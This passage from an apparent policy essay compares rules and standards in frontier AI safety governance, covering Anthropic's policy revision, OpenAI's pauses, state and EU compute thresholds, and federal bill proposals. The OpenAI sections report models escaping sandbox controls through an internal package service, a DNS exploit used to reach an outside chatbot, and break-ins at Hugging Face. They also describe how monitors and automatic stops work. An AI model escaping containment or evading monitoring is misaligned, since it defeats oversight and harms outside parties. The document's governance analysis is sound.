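Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should have announced the change before it broke a commitment, and reports that hardly anyone wants the company to keep the old promises merely because it made them. Even Oliver Habryka, one of the policy's sharpest critics, calls the old version unworkable. The critics' main complaint is that people relied on it. When a sceptic said that the first RSP left the conditions for a pause unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear". Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that Anthropic used the policy to recruit people who cared about safety and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation.

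Kaplow's model includes the benefit to applicants of knowing a criterion before they act. Here, job-seekers and campaigners also planned around the criterion, and they lost out when the company withdrew it. A vague standard would have given them less to rely on but also misled them less. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3.0, accepts part of the criticism. Mowshowitz reports that Thomas wrote that employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were and had shown poor judgment.

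Karnofsky replies that Anthropic's policy always allowed revisions and had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. He adds that he spent about a year pushing for version 3.0, so the company could hardly change its commitments at will. Mowshowitz answers that the new policy lets Anthropic cross a dangerous line first, while the old clause let it cross only after a rival had.

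Mowshowitz also argues that Karnofsky's position is circular. Public anger was the main penalty for breaking the old commitments, and Karnofsky treats that anger as a reason to make fewer of them. But the new Roadmap relies on embarrassment to enforce its goals. If companies learn that they can drop a promise and survive the criticism, they will have less to fear from missing a goal.

It is not yet clear whether goals are enough without a threat behind them. ASL-3 combined a reachable public goal with the threat of a pause, so its success fits both views. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were fairly easy compared with building a defence that works. A better test will come when meeting a Roadmap goal would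 delay a profitable release.

Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that danger could now increase gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Karnofsky would say that no such moment exists because the evidence stays ambiguous for a long time. Both may be right. An age limit for pilots makes someone act on a set date, even though a pilot's ability to fly doesn't suddenly fail at sixty. Anthropic's biology threshold similarly prompted the company to install safeguards in May 2025, although it didn't persuade other companies or governments that the danger had arrived.

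Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third, partly because the escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

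Having an outsider assess the evidence is probably the best answer to Karnofsky's argument that a threshold can tempt a company to misread it. Crossing the threshold could still trigger the same consequence. Karnofsky says that few reviewers have both the expertise and the independence, and that the company has little experience with them. Anthropic has moved partway toward outside assessment. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

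### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's framework already combined fixed thresholds with a duty to "sufficiently minimize" the risk above them. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and an accident then tested it.

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project thought that "a plain reading" put these models over the Critical threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the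 company has...* (2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on that point. A written threshold is of little use to outsiders if the company can decide when to say whether a model has crossed it.

On August 7, OpenAI determined that a different model, the forthcoming Astra, might have reached the Critical level. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It also said that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which it had called its foundation less than three months earlier.

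The same announcement contained a much more precise rule. If monitoring finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a presumptive rule, which fixes in advance what happens when nobody is sure. That works for a single training job because a mistaken pause may delay the job by only a few hours, but the rule would be much harder to keep if every unresolved doubt stopped a company's whole research programme.

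The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an incident on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, they missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

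By November, OpenAI had a central control system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved little time in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to give the order. To avoid such a delay, the monitoring system's automatic stop is more relevant. It now ends a job when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which replaces staff judgment with a rule.

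But monitoring is expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that it added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. That cost grows with every task, while the work of writing a rule does not.

### Judging a training run

On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a reinforcement learning run may start or continue. OpenAI aims to have a safety case for each run, but acknowledges that these cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

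卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI decides whether a training run can go ahead. After the team makes its argument, another member writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses and gives an independent view of the risk, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If anyone finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, OpenAI is to pause every run it affects.

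The guidelines therefore combine a standard with fixed procedures, much as Australia did when it made nursing-home inspectors discuss and defend their ratings. The vetoes favour caution. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve 30% of unsafe runs and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve an unsafe run less than 3% of the time, but at least one would stop a safe run 27% of the time. The real protection is probably weaker, because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company.

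*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends this approach to wider use. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and another before public release. The first step is large because the model gains access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real work by its coding agents. Before public release, OpenAI adds more safety tests and, for its most capable models, outside testing.

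During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. The models that escaped in July were in an environment that OpenAI had cut off from the internet, but they found a way out through an internal service for fetching software components. That environment would have passed a check for "no internet connection". Keeping models off the internet is therefore a less durable rule than it seems, even though it is simple and means the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The automatic stop is a better rule because it depends on what the model has done, although it works only if monitoring detects the behavior.

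### Google DeepMind and the mixture in practice

Google DeepMind also combines a threshold with judgment. Its policy, as quoted from 2025 in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, requires corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council to review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". The threshold determines when someone must act, and these bodies decide whether the plan is good enough.

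The table classifies the main criteria of the three companies.

| Criterion | Nearer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tests every three months (2023) | Rule | Anyone can count the days |
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards at a capability threshold (2023–2026) | Rule on paper, standard in use | Staff had to judge whether a model had crossed the line |
| Anthropic: "strong argument" (2026) | Standard | The content depends on who reviews the argument |
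| Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months (2026) | Rule | Outsiders can see whether a report has appeared |
| OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize" severe risk (2025) | Standard | Company leaders decide what is sufficient |
| OpenAI: pause unless staff disprove an alarm in 30 minutes (2026) | Presumptive rule | Doubt leads to a pause |
| OpenAI: a safety argument that any senior reviewer can veto (2026) | Standard | Each reviewer decides what is convincing |
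| OpenAI: stop a job if its model reaches the internet (2026) | Rule | Monitoring has only to establish a fact |
| Google DeepMind: response plan at an alert threshold (2025) | Threshold that triggers a standard | Councils decide whether the plan is adequate |

The companies mostly use rules for deadlines, reports and emergency stops, and standards for whether a model is safe enough. This division fits the theory of useful life, because a deadline does not get easier to meet as models become more capable. But meeting a deadline shows little about safety, since a company could fully comply by publishing an empty Risk Report every three months. Karnofsky accepts that the text of version 3.0 does not force the reports to be good, and hopes that outsiders will compare them and embarrass the companies whose reports are worst.

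### Competition and politics

Anthropic gave three reasons for its overhaul: the ambiguity of its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Only the first concerns the choice between rules and standards. Even with a perfect test for every threshold, Anthropic would have had to either pause while its competitors continued or break its promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.0 is therefore weak evidence that fixed thresholds inherently fail. A law that bound every developer would ease the competitive pressure, but it would not make the thresholds easier to measure.

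OpenAI's changes also have several possible causes. The Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and the discovery of security weaknesses all came within a few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and that both companies faced a voluntary federal review. Any of these might have led OpenAI to tighten its gates, whatever form its criteria took.

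Still, the two companies competed with each other under the same government. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI, which had no obvious obligation to stop for a set time, paused some of its most important work in August and again in September, so competition evidently does not prevent every pause. But OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, whereas Karnofsky feared that the old RSP would require a halt of years. A company can make up for two lost weeks, so these pauses do not show that any company would accept the delay Anthropic had once promised.

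## Thresholds and tests in frontier AI law

Unlike one company's policy, a law can hold every developer to the same threshold, but lawmakers still have to choose something officials can measure. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above $10^{26}$. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold in their own laws.

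### Why lawmakers count operations

A compute threshold is about as pure as a rule can be. A developer calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the training run. For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, will pass $10^{26}$ operations after about 145 days. The developer has to reserve the chips before it starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will cover the model. An official with access to the records can repeat the calculation in an afternoon.

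Choosing the number also took the states little effort, because they could copy it from the executive order and from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the third to use the same core template. A rule that takes so little effort to write can be worth having even if it goes out of date within a year or two.

Compute thresholds measure the resources used to train a model, not how dangerous it is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

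### Models on the wrong side of the line

By 2025, the training-compute thresholds already missed at least one of the most capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, included R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among its examples of the most capable models as of March that year. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek reported that R1's underlying model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The training that turned it into R1 added comparatively little. R1 therefore used about a third of the computation needed to reach the European threshold and a thirtieth of that needed to reach the American one.

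A law meant to cover the frontier would have missed R1, which experts considered a frontier model, though this does not show that R1 was dangerous. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while answering, although many models solve harder problems when given more time. The same amount of training compute can also mean different things in different fields. The 2023 executive order accounted for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at $10^{23}$ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

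A fixed compute threshold also tends to become over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper. With chips five times as fast, the 145-day run in the example would take 29 days, and many more companies could afford it. The states limit this problem with a second threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company with a model above $10^{26}$ operations has to publish some basic facts about it and report serious incidents. The revenue threshold also creates a gap, and the Legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. In *Trust but Verify*, a report published a year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi (2026) still lists which companies to cover as one of the choices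 California has to make.

### Ways under the line

SB 53 counts all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's compute total. Otherwise a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping at $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, releasing the model, and adding another $5 \times 10^{25}$ in an update.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a large model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and uses its answers to train a small one with $2 \times 10^{25}$. The small model may be nearly as capable, but SB 53 does not clearly count the large model's operations toward the small one's total. The large model still brings the developer under the law, but the developer need not publish a transparency report for the small one. A rival that trained on the large model's answers might not be covered at all. An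 earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) counted a distilled model as a frontier model if training it cost more than $5 million, but the replacement text dropped this provision.

There is no well-documented case of a developer keeping a model below either threshold to escape these laws. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because developers seldom publish their compute totals and release too few large models for anyone to look for bunching below the thresholds. Distilling a model doesn't show avoidance either, because developers also do it to get small models that cost less to run. But the motive for gaming is probably weak in the American states too. A French firm that hires a fiftieth employee takes on a lasting cost, while a large AI developer that crosses $10^{26}$ operations mostly has to publish documents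 of a kind it may already publish. Developers would have a much stronger motive to stay below the threshold if crossing it meant waiting months for a licence.

### Capability and risk thresholds

A law could instead base its threshold on what a model can do, or on how much harm it is likely to cause. Koessler and colleagues compare these options with compute. A capability threshold is a better proxy for risk than compute and is easier to evaluate than risk itself. A risk threshold directly states how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be, so it is the ideal test in theory, but it is unreliable in practice. The table applies the theory of useful life and gaming to all three thresholds.

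| Threshold | What someone has to find out | How it goes out of date | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | How many operations training used | Better methods get more ability from each operation | Distil a large model into a small one |
| Capability | What the model can do | Every new model passes the test | Test half-heartedly, so that the model looks weaker |
| Risk | How likely and how severe the harm is | People's tolerance of risk changes, usually slowly | Choose assumptions that give a low estimate |

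Other industries do use numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can verify that rate by testing alone. If no failure occurs in $N$ hours, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/N$, so a direct test would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, but AI developers have no comparable record of how the parts of a model fail.

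Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold, and then deciding mostly by the latter. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a certain weapon, and 1 in 100,000 succeeds. That gives one success per century on average. If society will tolerate one more per century, a model may raise each person's chance of success to 1 in 50,000, and testers can look for that level of help. But this capability threshold depends on a guess about how many people are trying. If the number is 10,000 a year, a model that gave only a tenth as much help would also add one success per century.

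A risk threshold also shifts a company's discretion from choosing the acceptable level of risk to estimating the risk. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in fixing the level, because the company can no longer persuade itself that a higher one would do. But they warn that a threshold also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve.

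### A yearly review that cannot change the number

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that policymakers arrange to adapt them over time, by changing the number or replacing compute with a different measure. SB 53 follows this advice only partly. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them.

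A main objection in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is that the law "lacks updateability". The group would let agencies set binding requirements based on the best practices that emerge in the industry. This would make criteria easier to replace, which matters more the faster they become outdated.

SB 53 also gives the department criteria for a good definition. Developers should be able to tell before training whether it covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. These aims are sensible and close to what Diver meant by transparency and accessibility, but they favour compute over other measures. Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, and a risk estimate is neither simple nor easy to verify. If the department gave these aims much weight, it would probably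 recommend a higher compute threshold rather than a better measure.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how the developer reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The legislature specified the severity of harm but left developers to decide what probability of that harm is acceptable.

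The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its replacement text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same structure. The table compares the three.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | Who settles the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models and companies | Above $10^{26}$ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Legislature |
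| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Legislature, though the developer first judges whether an incident counts |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Legislature, with the same proviso |
| Capability thresholds and safeguards | In the developer's framework | Same | Same | Developer |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York | Legislature, unless the developer proposes another schedule |
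| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Auditor |

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million in California. New York has the same maximum for a first violation but raises it to $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. In Kaplow's terms, the framework becomes a rule once the developer has published it. This spares the state most of the work of specifying the rule, which developers are better placed to do because they know more about their models than legislators do. It also lets developers choose what they can be fined for, since they can hardly break a promise of "appropriate" safeguards the way they can break a promise to stop at a particular test score.

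The theory therefore predicts that frameworks will become vaguer. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a recommendation less than two months after SB 53 took effect. This fits the prediction, but Anthropic did not cite the threat of a fine among its reasons. A fine of $1 million is small compared with the value of releasing a leading model, so it may do little to deter a breach or discourage precise promises, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit could do more.

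A developer can also change its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. All three laws require the developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but people who relied on the old wording get no advance notice. New York goes slightly further than California by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Its law also provides for rulemaking, which may let officials decide how much detail is enough.

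Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including the developer's own framework. The developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still picks the auditor, and the auditor assesses whether the developer kept its commitments rather than whether its model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

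None of these provisions is a gate in the full sense, because none requires an official to find a model safe before its release. New York does have a gate, but it is purely clerical. A large developer may not deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which lists names, addresses, owners and contacts.

### When an incident counts

Even the reporting deadlines, which look like the plainest rules in the state laws, depend on judgment, because they start to run only once a "critical safety incident" has happened. On the wording of SB 53, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may not have counted as one. The law covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured, and no death or injury is known to have resulted from the break-in. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion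 in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Someone has to judge whether the break-in met those conditions.

A 15-day deadline is of little use if the developer can reasonably decide that nothing reportable has happened. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* removed the condition about death or injury, so any "loss of control" of a frontier model would count. That definition would cover more incidents, but it leaves open what losing control means. For example, people could disagree about whether OpenAI lost control of the agent it needed two and a half hours to stop in September.

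California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, so a company might gain time by putting off its conclusion that one has occurred. New York's 72 hours instead run from when the developer learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The standard protects the deadline rule from gaming, much as an anti-abuse clause does in tax law, but it may lead to disputes over what the company knew and when.

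### The standard that New York dropped

New York's 2025 bill had come much closer to a real gate. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. The attorney general could have sought a court order against the developer, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", but a test of unreasonable risk is closer to negligence, because a developer that took enough care would not violate the ban.

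This was a pure standard, and the cost model partly supports it. Only a handful of companies train models at this level, so a study to determine how much risk is acceptable would apply to few cases, and its results might hold for only one generation of models. Americans for Responsible Innovation favoured the duty because, unlike a framework written by the developer, it would give the public recourse against a company that kept its published promises but was still unsafe.

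Under the ban, a developer deciding whether to release a model could not have known what a court would later call unreasonable. According to Calfee and Craswell's analysis, that uncertainty could have made the developer too cautious or too bold, and excessive boldness was more likely if the release was worth far more than $10 million. The replacement text omits the ban.

### Europe's presumption

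The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can impose the duties on a model below the threshold. The Commission can also amend the threshold without a new act of parliament. A mismatch between the threshold and a model's capabilities is therefore less of a problem than in California. EU officials could have applied the duties to a model like R1, although they would have had to spend time examining it. How well the presumption works will depend on whether the Commission uses these powers, since the FAA's age-60 rule shows that exemptions can exist in law without being granted in practice.

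Once a model is covered, most of the duties are standards. The developer must evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep it adequately secure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 turns some of these standards into rules, such as reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Each developer sets its own criteria for the central question of how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues had suggested that risk thresholds could help specify which safety measures are proportionate to the likelihood and severity of a harm, as the Act requires.

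The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of what it will treat as adequate. Its first decisions will matter more than most precedents because there are so few developers, and all of them have lawyers who will read the decisions. The standards could soon work like rules if the Commission publishes its reasons, but if it settles cases privately, each developer will have to guess what it considers adequate.

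### Proposals for a federal gate

By early December 2026, three bills in the US Congress would have gone further than state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive separately proposed combining a fixed waiting period with a power to block in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). An earlier bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October. Under that bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

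| Proposal | Who settles the criterion's content | When | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Regulator, with no binding safety standards to apply | When it considers a block | Little guidance until there are some decisions to read |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator | At each request to release a model | The costs of judgment recur with every model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Regulator for any limit on the growth of capabilities; courts for liability | Before training for a limit; after harm for liability | Developers have a reason to do more than the limit requires |
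| Anthropic's leaked bill | Court | When the government asks for a block | Models go ahead when the evidence is unclear |
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress, though an agency may lengthen it | Before training | Developers plan around it, and may split or relabel releases |
| Amodei's power to block | Government | Case by case | Results depend on the reviewers' skill and independence |

When the FRONTIER Act first appeared in July, its sponsor said it would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three bills. A developer could meet every disclosure requirement and still not know what would lead the regulator to block its model.

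The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. It resembles the coding agent's gate, but at this scale delay may matter far more than the cost of studies and reviews. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model is worth $5 million a day to its developer and customers, and that judging it takes 10 days longer than checking it against a written limit. The standard then costs $50 million more per model than a rule. To be worth that, judgment would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion accident by 5 percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.05 points. People who expect catastrophes on the larger scale can therefore reasonably prefer judgment, provided they also believe that the reviewers are good at it.

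The bills also differ in how they treat models whose safety is uncertain. Suppose tests of ten models show that three are safe and one is dangerous, and leave six in doubt. A licensing regulator that approves only models shown to be safe would approve three. A government that had to prove imminent danger in court would block one at most. The two laws could define unacceptable danger in the same words and still treat the six uncertain models differently. Since Anthropic's own tests left it in a "zone of ambiguity" for months, the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the criterion.

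### A fixed wait beside a power to block

Amodei would bar a developer from using a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can check them. Lifland (2026) quotes the plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and supports the idea, but wants a longer wait.

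Anyone can count 60 days, and the number means the same for next year's models as for this year's. But the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which is a standard. A developer could release ten models in a row, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none was significantly better. It could also describe its work as safety research, since some methods make a model both more obedient and more useful. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about two months to the time it takes to develop AI that can fully automate AI research, but this estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

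Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated their figure for superintelligence with a model from the same research group, so the two estimates are not independent. Both are also highly uncertain. The delay is fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses it as plainly inadequate, and Gould and Bostock estimate that it would cause a delay of 37 days. All these critics published within two days of Amodei's essay. They could do so because he had given a number, whereas nobody could have calculated the effect of a promise to wait "as long as safety requires".

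Under Amodei's plan, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This would let officials respond to dangers Congress had not foreseen, but a developer that had planned for 60 days might face 180. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined process without arbitrary or secret decisions. A fixed process can make these judgments fairer without defining acceptable risk. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but would still prefer that the government make them rather than the companies.

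A third part of the plan deals with developers that do only the minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval Amodei's view that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care. Montana's later speed law similarly combines a limit with a duty of care. A developer that has waited its 60 days would still have a reason to look for dangers the rule did not mention, but it would lose some of the certainty that makes a rule attractive.

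### Safety cases or a cap on computing

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against using safety cases judged by outside auditors as the main gate. Because nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Guidance on what makes a good case would be hard to write, and regulators might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover would prefer a fixed limit for now, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

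Westover argues for a rule as the second-best choice. Westover thinks a competent body weighing everything at each moment would be ideal, but that nobody could agree on one or write it into law. The proposed limits are deliberately over-inclusive and would hold back harmless research along with dangerous research. Westover accepts this because AI development at full speed already looks unsafe. The FAA defended its age-60 rule in much the same way.

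In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose another fixed limit, under which a company could use at most 15% of its computing for research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Unlike the $10^{26}$ threshold, the cap would not become outdated merely because training methods improved, since it is set as a share of a company's computing. It could still become too loose if each unit of computing produced faster progress.

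The cap would take more work to apply than a count of training operations. Someone has to sort a company's computing into research on capabilities, research on safety and service to customers, and the company gains by classifying capabilities research as safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors verify regular reports of how each company uses its chips. Lifland argues that even a waiting period needs such checks, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden research on computers that nobody monitors.

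## Gates used many times: driverless cars and medical devices

Most frontier AI laws don't require an official to approve a model before release, but California requires official approval before driverless cars are deployed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a similar gate for medical devices. Both regulators have years of practice, and they can count crashes and missed diagnoses far more easily than anyone can count AI catastrophes. If the cost model is right that rules are worth writing once enough similar requests arrive, these two fields should rely on rules more than frontier AI laws do.

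### California's staged permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) decides whether a company may charge for rides in them. A company that wants to expand into new areas needs the DMV's approval first. For example, the DMV approved changes to Waymo's service on November 21, 2025. Waymo then asked the commission to accept matching changes to its paid rides, and the commission ruled in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval. Some of that time may have passed before Waymo applied.

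The DMV issues its permits in three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Regulations the DMV finalised on April 28, 2026 set a minimum number of test miles for each step. The table combines the summary in Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) with the adopted text, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

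| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | Driverless miles, before deployment | Test miles for each later expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cars | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

According to Sidley, no other state requires a specific number of test miles. Sidley also cites research suggesting that a company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety as measured by deaths and injuries. Even for ordinary crashes, 50,000 miles provides very little evidence of safety. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) put human drivers at 4.06 crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At that rate, a car has an 82% chance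 of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. A car that crashes twice as often still has a 67% chance.

The 25,000-mile minimum also becomes easier to meet as fleets grow. According to a California State Assembly paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. At that average pace, its cars covered 25,000 miles in about ten hours, although only miles under a testing permit count towards an expansion. Ten test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would reach the minimum in 25 days. The rule therefore mainly keeps out companies with almost no experience, and it was probably easy to write because nobody had to work out how many miles would prove a car safe.

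### What the DMV counts and what it judges

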